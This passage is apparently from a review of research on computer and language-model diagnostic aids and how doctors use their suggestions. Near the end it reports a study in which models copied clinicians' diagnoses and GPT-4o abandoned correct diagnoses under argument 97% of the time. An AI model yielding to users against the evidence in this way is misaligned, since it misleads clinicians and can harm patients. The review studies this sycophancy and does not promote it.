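### Did it matter where the right diagnosis appeared?

Friedman and colleagues called the 117 losses "negative consultations", but it wasn't clear what had caused them. The program might have displayed something misleading, or it might have displayed the right diagnosis and the doctor overlooked or misunderstood it. The first problem requires improving the program, while the second requires improving how the list is shown or how doctors are trained. Researchers need to know what was on the screen to tell which problem occurred.

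Berner, Maisiak and colleagues therefore studied QMR again in 2003 and saved the program's screens. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* reports on 70 internal medicine residents. Each had two to four hours of training on QMR and two months of online access to it, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the results than in a one-day experiment. The residents then diagnosed four difficult cases on paper. Every case was rare or atypical, but the correct diagnosis was in QMR's knowledge base, and a skilled user could get the program to display it among the top 20 suggestions.

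For each case, the resident went through these steps:

1. Read the case and wrote a differential diagnosis without help.
2. Used QMR in any way he or she liked.
3. Saved the last QMR screen as a text file.
4. Revised the differential, which could contain up to 20 diagnoses.

The 70 residents produced 280 cases, but eight of the saved screens went missing, which left 272. For each case, the researchers recorded whether the correct diagnosis was on the resident's first list, where it ranked on the saved screen, and whether it was on the final list. They grouped the ranks in fives and called the first ten places prominent.

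Residents who already had the correct diagnosis on their own list before reading QMR's advice were more likely to get QMR to display it in the top ten. Since everyone had the same cases and the same program, the difference must have come from how they used the program. Perhaps residents who suspected the right disease entered the findings that pointed to it. They may also have kept adjusting their entries until that disease came up.

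Either way, the residents who had missed the diagnosis, and so most needed to see it near the top of the screen, were less likely to find it there. The same process could also give a doctor false reassurance. If a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia and enters mainly the findings that suggest it, the program will probably rank pneumonia first. The doctor may then take the ranking as a second opinion, even though it largely reflects the doctor's own choice of findings. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers tracked only correct diagnoses.

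The QMR study seems to conflict with the ILIAD pilot, in which the program's accuracy didn't depend on how experienced the user was. Both findings can be true, because an experienced doctor may still have the wrong idea about a difficult case, and having the right idea seems to be what mattered in the QMR study. With only 16 participants, the pilot could also have missed a modest effect of experience.

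The residents' first diagnoses also strongly anchored their final ones. Researchers had seen similar behavior with other kinds of advice. Berner and colleagues mention earlier work in which doctors were reluctant to change plans they had already made, and a case in which a doctor repeatedly ignored a computer's warning of a drug overdose.

Residents who started with the right diagnosis were right to keep it. The more worrying cases are those in which a resident missed the diagnosis at first, saw it on the screen and still left it out. These omissions are hard to excuse because the scoring allowed up to 20 diagnoses on the final list. A resident could add a suggestion without dropping another diagnosis, and could even have copied out QMR's top 20 without judging any of them. For the same reason, adding a diagnosis in this study is only weak evidence that a resident was ready to act on it.

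Finally, changes in the residents' diagnoses depended on whether the correct diagnosis was in QMR's top ten. This helps with the question about negative consultations, because inattention alone wouldn't produce that pattern. It suggests that what the program displayed had some influence on how the doctors changed their diagnoses.

The residents partly determined the ranking themselves, so the result doesn't prove that moving a diagnosis up the list makes doctors more likely to accept it. Among those who initially missed the diagnosis, the ones who got QMR to display it prominently may also have understood the case better, and they might have accepted it from any position. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same diagnoses, shuffled separately for each person.

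The grouping also limits what the result means for newer systems. The "prominent" group includes the top ten suggestions, and the study compared it with everything else. GPT-4's lists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had five entries, all of which would have counted as prominent. The earlier study wasn't designed to test whether doctors treat the second suggestion differently from the first.

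### First-year residents and DXplain

In *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool* (2012), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues entered the findings into DXplain themselves and showed every resident the same list of possible diagnoses. This removed the step that had complicated the QMR study. They invited 75 first-year residents at Massachusetts General Hospital, and 20 completed the study.

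The three cases came from real patients who turned out to have ovarian cancer, colon cancer and appendicitis. For each case, the residents gave a most likely diagnosis, up to two others and the further action each called for. They then saw DXplain's list of 15 to 20 diseases and answered again. The correct diagnosis was at the top of the list in all three cases.

The table shows how many of the 20 residents improved their answers in each case.

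| Change after seeing the list | Ovarian cancer | Colon cancer | Appendicitis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added the correct diagnosis | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Moved it to first place | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Added a correct further action | 13 | 3 | 4 |

The most revealing case was a patient with ovarian cancer whose bloating, abdominal pain and frequent urination led most residents to suspect bowel and urinary tract problems. Only three of the 20 residents listed ovarian cancer at first. After seeing DXplain's list, 13 of the other 17 added it, a correction rate of 76%, and the three who had already listed it kept it. Residents could include only three diagnoses in their final list, so adding one took more commitment than in the QMR study.

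Only six residents put ovarian cancer first, but 13 added a correct next step, so scoring only the first diagnosis would have captured less than half of the effect. However, four residents saw ovarian cancer at the top of the list and still left it out of their three diagnoses.

The residents took an average of 2.3 minutes per case between submitting their first and second answers, which left little time to look anything up. Feldman and colleagues conclude that anchoring can be overcome, and the ovarian cancer case supports this.

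But the researchers deliberately chose cases in which DXplain's first suggestion was correct, so a resident who simply trusted it would have done as well as one who weighed the evidence. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether residents would over-rely on a wrong first suggestion or find a correct diagnosis further down the list. The researchers call for studies of cases where the correct diagnosis is lower on the list. They also worked for the laboratory that develops DXplain and earns royalties from it.

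The same paper reports a survey of repeat DXplain users between 2001 and 2011. Of the 6,063 who replied, 4,301 (71%) said the program had suggested appropriate diseases they hadn't considered. People who found the program useless presumably didn't become repeat users, and an appropriate suggestion may still turn out to be wrong. Even so, the replies suggest that doctors noticed diagnoses on the list that they hadn't thought of.

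### Second looks, hard cases and weak programs

None of these studies had a group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so a second look may account for some of the 232 gains and some of the 117 losses in Friedman and colleagues' study. If a second look alone would have raised accuracy by six percentage points, the programs contributed nothing on average.

The difference between the two programs is the best evidence that the effect didn't come only from taking a second look at each case. ILIAD and QMR users both took a second look, but the effect was more than twice as large with QMR. If the two groups of users were otherwise similar, at least part of QMR's effect must have come from the program. The difference doesn't show how either program would compare with spending ten minutes with a textbook.

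The choice of cases makes the results hard to apply to an ordinary clinic. Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) later studied doctors' confidence, using the same number of cases and groups of the same size. Friedman told the magazine Today's Hospitalist, in *You think the diagnosis is correct*, that the cases were quite difficult and often left out the biopsies or scans that would have led straight to the diagnosis. Leaving these out makes sense in a study, because doctors don't need a list of alternatives once a biopsy has settled the diagnosis. But a doctor with a real patient can order the biopsy, and may do so without having listed the right disease.

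The studies also required every participant to consult the program. In practice, a doctor has to want advice first, and one who is confident but wrong about pneumonia has no obvious reason to spend several minutes entering findings into QMR. Even a program that corrected most of the misdiagnoses in the cases doctors entered would do little good if they used it mainly for cases they had already diagnosed correctly.

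The correction rate of 20% depends on the programs as well as the doctors, because nobody can correct a diagnosis from a list that doesn't contain the right answer. If the programs listed the right answer in 38% of the cases that Friedman and colleagues' participants had missed, as ILIAD did across all cases in the pilot, then the participants took up about half of the correct suggestions they were given. The share would be higher if the programs tended to miss the same cases as the doctors, which seems likely. We can't tell from the published totals whether doctors ignored a lot of good advice or accepted most of the little they got.

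For the same reason, the residents in the QMR study may have anchored partly because of their experience with the program. They had used it for two months, and if most of its suggestions were poor, they had some reason to trust their own diagnoses over its list. Doctors using a more accurate system might be more willing to change a diagnosis, which would help when the system was right and do more harm when it was wrong.

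## Randomised trials of language models as diagnostic aids

The studies of early diagnosis programs couldn't separate the effect of the program from the effect of looking at the case a second time. Four randomised trials of language models, reported between 2024 and 2026, compared doctors who could use a model with doctors who couldn't. Their main results range from no benefit to a gain of 12 percentage points.

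### AMIE against internet search

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that they had trained further on medical questions, conversations and notes. They used 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles with confirmed answers.

Twenty American internists worked in pairs matched for experience, and both members of a pair read the same cases. Each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. For each case, one member of the pair, chosen at random, then revised their list using AMIE, with search also allowed. The other revised theirs using search engines and medical references. Specialists who had read the full case report scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

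| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE was barely better than search at getting the right diagnosis into first place. Its advantage was further down the doctors' lists.

The 33.6% baseline pools both groups. The published gains and losses imply that the AMIE group started at 31.1% and the search group at 36.1%, so the AMIE group improved by about 21 points and the search group by about 8. The gap between these improvements is larger than the gap between the groups' final scores.

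With AMIE, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 of the 208 cases where they had missed it, a correction rate of 35%. They dropped it in 11 of the 94 cases where they had already listed it, a misleading rate of 12%. With search, the rates were 19% (37 of 193) and 11% (12 of 109). Compared with search, AMIE nearly doubled the correction rate and hardly increased the misleading rate. At these rates, AMIE would lower accuracy only for doctors who already listed the right diagnosis in more than 75% of cases. The threshold for ILIAD and QMR in Friedman and colleagues' study was 56%, but the comparison is rough because the cases were different.

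AMIE is no longer a strong model. OpenAI's o3, now an older model too, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). That is about twice AMIE's rate on what appear to be mostly the same cases.

### What the doctors left off their lists

Doctors using AMIE scored seven points lower than AMIE alone, although most had room for more suggestions. They could list up to ten diagnoses, but half of their lists had eight or fewer. The average list grew from 6.4 entries to 7.6.

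McDuff and colleagues released the lists as a data file, but their paper doesn't analyse which of AMIE's entries the doctors left out. The totals give a rough idea of how many correct suggestions the doctors adopted. AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 177 cases, and the doctors in the AMIE group had listed it before seeing AMIE's suggestions in 94, so AMIE had a right answer that the doctor lacked in at least 83 cases. If AMIE was as accurate on the cases the doctors had missed as on the whole set, it had one in about 122. The doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases, so they adopted somewhere between 60% and 88% of the correct suggestions. That assumes every gain came from AMIE, but some probably came from the doctors' second look at the case.

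It also assumes that the doctors saw the list that the specialists scored, which isn't quite true. For the scored list, the researchers asked AMIE to cover many possibilities. The question on the doctors' screen was slightly different and also asked for reasons, and the doctors could ask follow-up questions. A diagnosis on the scored list may never have appeared on the doctor's screen, so the doctors may not be responsible for all seven points.

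The researchers based their explanations on interviews with five of the 20 doctors. The doctors tended to anchor on their first list, and the researchers think that making them write it down may have strengthened the effect. Several said that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support. They also wanted AMIE to indicate when its answers were uncertain, to help them decide how far to trust it.

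McDuff and colleagues also suggest that the doctors used their expertise to filter out inaccurate or irrelevant suggestions. The doctors surely removed some bad ones, but the specialists rated AMIE's unfiltered lists as more appropriate than the assisted doctors' lists (4.34 against 4.06 out of 5), so it is hard to believe that the filtering helped overall.

The doctors fell short even though they saw the images and tables in each case, while AMIE had only the text. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study.

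### GPT-4 against the usual references

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each had an hour for up to six cases, which came from a set that Berner and colleagues had used in 1994 to evaluate early computer programs for diagnosis. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training.

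For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score for these answers was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit on this score is unlikely.

The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4. Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, says in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* that adding a doctor to GPT-4 reduced diagnostic accuracy. The trial gives some support for that, but the score measures much more than accuracy, and the 16-point estimate is based on 18 GPT-4 answers, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

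The published scores fit a maximum of 19 points per case: three for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the evidence for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. If so, GPT-4 scored about three points more than the doctors who used it. A doctor with nine minutes for a case could lose three points by writing brief notes, while a language model can easily fill every box. Graders also didn't penalise sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. The scoring could therefore explain a good part of the gap, even if GPT-4 wasn't much better at finding the disease.

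It may also have hidden a benefit to the doctors. When Goh and colleagues looked only at the final diagnosis, the odds that it was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which is compatible with a substantial improvement or none.

The researchers mainly attribute the gap to prompting. They had refined the prompt for the runs without a doctor, whereas the doctors got no training, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used ChatGPT less than once a month or had never used it. Access to GPT-4 was associated with scores 5 points higher among doctors who used ChatGPT more often, and with no difference among the rest. That fits the explanation, but it's weak evidence because the estimate for the more experienced group runs from −7 to 16 points. Prompting can't fully explain the gap for other systems either, since doctors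 using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, even though its interface already contained the case and a suggested question.

Goh and colleagues couldn't test for anchoring because they didn't record what the doctors thought before consulting GPT-4. They also didn't measure trust. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survive used GPT-4, so distrust didn't keep them from consulting it, but they could still have read a correct suggestion and rejected it.

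A later trial by some of the same researchers, again with GPT-4, found no such gap. Cohen describes it in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Doctors had to decide what to do next in five cases, such as whether to biopsy a lung mass at once or wait. The chatbot alone did better than doctors with only search and references, and doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Perhaps doctors accept advice about treatment more easily than advice about diagnosis, though the two trials differed in other ways too.

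GPT-4 is well behind current models. A better model would probably raise the 92%, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the 76%.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In both trials the patient's findings had already been written up, but in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) the doctors had to collect them. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The patient answered only what the doctor asked, and the doctor could request a physical examination but no scans or laboratory tests.

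In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor also saw suggestions from the Medsys AI-Clinical Assistant. This system listened to the conversation and kept updating a list of diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to do. It used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both since surpassed, and searched a collection of clinical guidelines. The doctors didn't have to type anything or think of a prompt.

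The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses for each patient. The right one was among them in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the estimated gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The adjusted gain for the first diagnosis alone was smaller, at 9.2 points, and could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

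The comparison favoured the assistant, because the doctors working without it weren't allowed to look anything up. In the AMIE trial, search and references alone raised the doctors' top-ten accuracy by 8 points. Cusacovich and colleagues say their result doesn't show what the assistant would add for doctors with their normal resources. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

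The researchers ran the assistant in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it, so we can estimate how often a doctor's first diagnosis would have matched the assistant's leading suggestion anyway. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, suggestion hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, suggestion shown |
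| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestion made doctors more likely to agree with it, by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. If the doctors had been good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, the first increase would have been much larger than the second. Accuracy rose because the assistant was right more often than wrong. But the numbers are small, and the researchers found that the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance.

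They also report that the assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and did harm in the easiest quarter. I find this suspicious, and other readers probably would too.

The researchers called a case hard if the doctors without the assistant had got it wrong in the same trial. There were only about three such attempts per case, so an ordinary case could look hard by chance, and the assistant would then seem to have helped. Chance could also make a case look easy and the assistant look harmful. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

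### Prof. Valmed: faster but no more accurate

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model system that the European Union has cleared for sale as a medical product. Johannes Knitza and colleagues, who posted the trial as a preprint without peer review, randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three cases with or without the system. The cases were Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

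The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the system and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took an average of 94 seconds per case with the system and 206 seconds without it.

Prof. Valmed alone also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases. The trial had only three cases, and a system that solves just one of them gets that score, so the result is weak evidence of its general accuracy. MedPage Today doesn't name the model Prof. Valmed runs on, so it's hard to tell whether newer models have surpassed it, but o3's results on other difficult cases suggest that better advice was possible.

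The physicians seem to have followed the system closely, as Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Physicians in the group with Prof. Valmed were already too confident, and the advice made them more so. Their accuracy rose from 22% before the advice to 33% after it, while their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%.

### Why the results differ

| System | Underlying model | Doctors without it could use | Outcome | Without it | With it | System alone |
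| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE | PaLM 2 | search and references | right diagnosis in top ten | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-4 | search and references | reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Medsys | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | nothing | right diagnosis in top three | 65% | 75% | not clearly different from the doctors |
| Prof. Valmed | not named | their usual resources | right diagnosis first | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

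Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. With AMIE, doctors were 7 points ahead of the search group on the top ten diagnoses but 1 point ahead on the first. With Medsys, the unadjusted gain was 10 points on the top three and 6 on the first. With Prof. Valmed, the difference was 10 points on the top three and −2 on the first. None of these contrasts is conclusive alone, but all three suggest that doctors are more willing to add an AI system's diagnosis to their list than to put it first.

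For a patient like the woman with the blood clot, adding that diagnosis may be enough, provided the doctor then orders the scan. These trials provide almost no evidence about that step. McDuff and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues recorded diagnoses but not the tests doctors would have ordered next. Goh and colleagues asked about next steps but included the answers in the total score.

The interfaces also differed in how much the doctor had to do. ChatGPT users had to decide what to ask, AMIE users started with a suggested question, and Medsys users only had to look at the screen. The gap between the doctor and the system was widest for ChatGPT and absent for Medsys. Easier access to the advice may explain this order by helping doctors use it, but differences in scoring could also explain it. A small gap isn't always a good sign. Doctors using Prof. Valmed matched its performance almost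 exactly, apparently because they followed it whether it was right or wrong.

None of the four trials compared a list with a single answer or varied when the doctor saw the advice, so they can't show which of these features matters.

### Would AI do better without the doctor?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with or without it in tasks such as diagnosis. The essay is based on other people's studies. According to Medical Economics, they rely partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a human improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone.

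Emanuel argues in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one. The formula for correction and misleading rates supports him if the AI's answer replaces the doctor's first diagnosis. At 99.9% accuracy, a doctor who caught half of the AI's errors could wrongly overrule only about one right answer in 2,000 before doing more harm than good. But Medsys's leading suggestion was right in about 62% of consultations. At that accuracy, a doctor who caught half of its errors could wrongly overrule up to 30% of its right answers without doing more harm than good. The argument gets stronger as models improve, but it is weak at the accuracy levels seen in these trials.

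Some of the essay's comparisons are also unfair to doctors. It compares o3's 60% with 15.9% for a group of 20 internists, which matches McDuff and colleagues' figure for doctors before they had looked anything up. Those doctors reached 24.3% with search and only 25.2% with AMIE, so o3 is still far ahead. In another study the essay cites, doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest in AI, as Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs an AI-based healthcare company.

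The American Medical Association (AMA) disagrees with the essay. At its annual meeting, the AMA had adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions by itself. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objects that some of the studies behind the essay are simulations rather than blinded experiments (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*). He also points to a study in which most patients struggled to get useful help from chatbots.

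The complaint about simulation applies to the trials of AMIE, GPT-4 and Medsys, but the complaint about blinding doesn't, because their graders didn't know which answers came from doctors with AI. The point about patients is also a good one, because a model that diagnoses a well-written case may do much worse when a frightened patient doesn't mention a swollen calf. A study in which physicians judged AMIE better than doctors at taking a history partly answers this, but its patients were simulated too.

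Whyte also told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that he doesn't consider performing a diagnostic test to be practising medicine. He may be right, but that doesn't answer a claim about who diagnoses more accurately. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, makes the more useful objection that better performance on a task doesn't necessarily leave patients better off. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure.

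The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics, and says unsettled regulation, liability and payment rules are holding this up. Robert Wachter, a prominent physician usually cited among the critics, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, accepts that the human sometimes makes the result worse. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises an AMA framework for AI agents that bases clinical authority on evidence and allows human oversight to change as the evidence does. Under that principle, a trial in real patients could justify giving AI more authority over diagnosis, but it would have to compare AI alone with doctors who have both AI and their usual resources.

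## Experiments on timing: suggestions before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

An AI system could suggest pulmonary embolism to the woman's doctor before the doctor has asked her anything, or after the doctor has written "pneumonia". An early suggestion might prompt the doctor to ask about her calf. It might also lead the doctor to consider only the diseases the AI lists. A late suggestion lets the doctor form an independent view first, but the doctor may then keep that view, as the residents who used QMR did in Berner and colleagues' 2003 study.

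Researchers have meant two different things by "early" advice. In the older experiments, it comes before the doctor gathers information. In the language model trials, doctors have the whole written case from the start, and "early" means only that they see the advice before giving their own answer. The advice therefore can't change which questions they ask the patient, because that information has already been collected.

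### Lists that appear before the first question

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues tested the first kind of early advice with 297 GPs in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. For each patient, the GP read a short introduction, then asked for any history, examination findings and test results they wanted. A researcher on the phone chose the matching answers from a prepared set.

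The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. One group got no suggestions. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds before asking any questions, and could view it again later. The late group first gave a diagnosis, then saw the conditions that their questions hadn't yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their diagnosis. DXplain generated the full lists from only the patient's background and main complaint, and they averaged 17 diagnoses. Each GP saw the diagnoses in a random order, so none was consistently listed first.

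GPs without suggestions (the control group) were right in 63% of cases, the early group in 69% and the late group in 65%. The early group's gain amounts to one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The late group's gain could be due to chance. The researchers compared the early and late groups only with the control group, not with each other, but judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between them could also be due to chance.

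Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the experiment with 150 Greek doctors. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high with early suggestions as without any, and 1.40 times as high when the researchers pooled the two countries. In both countries, doctors in the late group rarely changed their first diagnosis, which is better evidence that they had already made up their minds than the accuracy figures are.

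The early list doesn't seem to have worked by making doctors search longer. In the English trial, the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how many questions the GPs asked or how long they took. The GPs may have asked different questions or interpreted the same answers differently, but the number of questions can't show which.

The design also favoured the list. The correct diagnosis was always on it, and was always less common than its main competitor. One patient had an embolism that could pass for a chest infection. Any reminder to look past the obvious could therefore help with all nine patients. In an ordinary surgery, most people who seem to have a chest infection do have one, and the trial couldn't show whether the list would lead a GP away from that diagnosis when it was correct. The trial also couldn't test whether doctors anchor on the diagnosis a machine rates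 most likely, because the list didn't single one out.

For *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) then built the idea into a working health record system. When the GP typed in the patient's complaint, the program listed 16 to 22 diagnoses, grouped into common, uncommon and rare, and it reordered them as the GP recorded symptoms. Thirty-four London GPs used their usual record system in ten-minute appointments with six actors playing patients. On a later day, they used the prototype with six other actors.

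The GPs' main diagnosis was right in 49.5% of consultations without the prototype and 58% with it. The right diagnosis was among those they listed in 59% and 68%. With the prototype, they also chose appropriate management more often, but they didn't order significantly more tests or take significantly longer, and the actors were equally satisfied. The GPs recorded about 12 coded findings per patient with the prototype, up from fewer than two without it.

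Every GP used the prototype in the second session, so practice could explain some of the gain. The researchers looked for improvement within each session and found none that was statistically significant. But they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each further case in the first session. If that rise were real, six cases of practice would raise the odds by 77%, more than the 41% they attribute to the prototype. The estimate is also compatible with no improvement, so the check doesn't show whether practice contributed to the gain.

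Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, got a different result with Isabel, the reminder program described earlier. They recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors in Canada, and gave half of each group access to Isabel after the patient's main complaint and the other half after all the information was available. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, states that they expected early use to help most. Patient Safety Learning's 2021 summary of the same title as the paper reports that Isabel increased both the number of hypotheses and the chance of a correct diagnosis, whether participants used it early or late.

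### AI first or AI second

The main randomised comparison using a language model was led from Stanford. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working alongside a doctor. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4. The trial used the same cases and 19-point score as an earlier study by Goh and colleagues.

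In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case with their answer and chose whether to revise it. The system could also produce a synthesis, which was a table showing whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw the synthesis immediately, while the AI-first group could ask for it.

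Doctors who saw the AI's suggestions before making their own diagnosis scored 85% on average, those who saw them afterwards scored 82%, and those who had only references scored 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders was 3 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the suggestions first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw them second (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale.

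The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, not a separate control group, so the group's improvement includes any gain they would have made from a second look alone. After the advice, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in about 80.

Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's answer is more persuasive when doctors see it before completing their own. That would explain the better decisions in the AI-first group, but the effect isn't necessarily good. GPT-4 outscored the doctors on these cases, so a doctor could score well either by anchoring on its answer or by using it to think more widely. Only cases where the AI was wrong would show the difference.

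The doctors in both groups did much better than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, who scored 76% with GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system for the difference, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. They may be right, but their doctors also watched a live demonstration, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Every doctor who used the AI had access to the synthesis, so its separate effect is unknown. A third of the AI-second group read the AI's output without conversing with it further, and all of them still changed some of their answers.

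### An AI that has seen the doctor's answer

In Everett and colleagues' trial, putting the AI second often didn't produce the two independent opinions it was supposed to. They examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. They had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer when making its own assessment.

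In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The researchers first gave each model the case alone, then the case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, plus an instruction to do its own analysis. They wrote the clinician's input themselves, and no doctors took part.

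When the models saw an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis in their own lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that increase is copying. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points, though the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, which is from the same family as the model in Everett and colleagues' trial. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro showed almost no drop.

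Suppose the doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia is right for 70 of 100 patients like the woman. An AI that sees only the findings might name pneumonia for 63 of those 70 and for 9 of the other 30. When it agrees with the doctor, pneumonia is right 63 times in 72, or 88%. Now suppose the AI also sees the doctor's answer, and this leads it to name pneumonia for 67 of the 70 and 21 of the 30. When it agrees with the doctor, pneumonia is now right 67 times in 88, or 76%, which is hardly better than the 70% for the doctor's diagnosis alone. The AI also agrees with the doctor's wrong diagnosis for 12 more patients, and a second opinion should have caught those errors.

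A model that ignores the doctor isn't ideal either. Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models after the models had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The GPT-5 versions with reasoning did so only 6 to 7% of the time, but they accepted a correct argument against a wrong diagnosis only about 27% of the time.

In the three models where the researchers tried it, adding a sentence saying the clinician was unsure restored the correct diagnoses that misleading input had removed, and kept the benefit of expert input. Lopez and colleagues also advise getting an independent list of diagnoses from easily swayed models before entering any human reasoning. The doctor can still write down a diagnosis before reading the list, as long as they enter only the case and compare the two afterward, which keeps both opinions independent. Even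 then, the doctor's choice of which findings to enter can influence the model's list, as it could with QMR.

### PULSE after the doctor's diagnosis or alongside the case

Huang and colleagues compared similar arrangements on 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's output and diagnosed it again (serial use). Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start (concurrent use). Each doctor gave one main diagnosis and three alternatives, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers.

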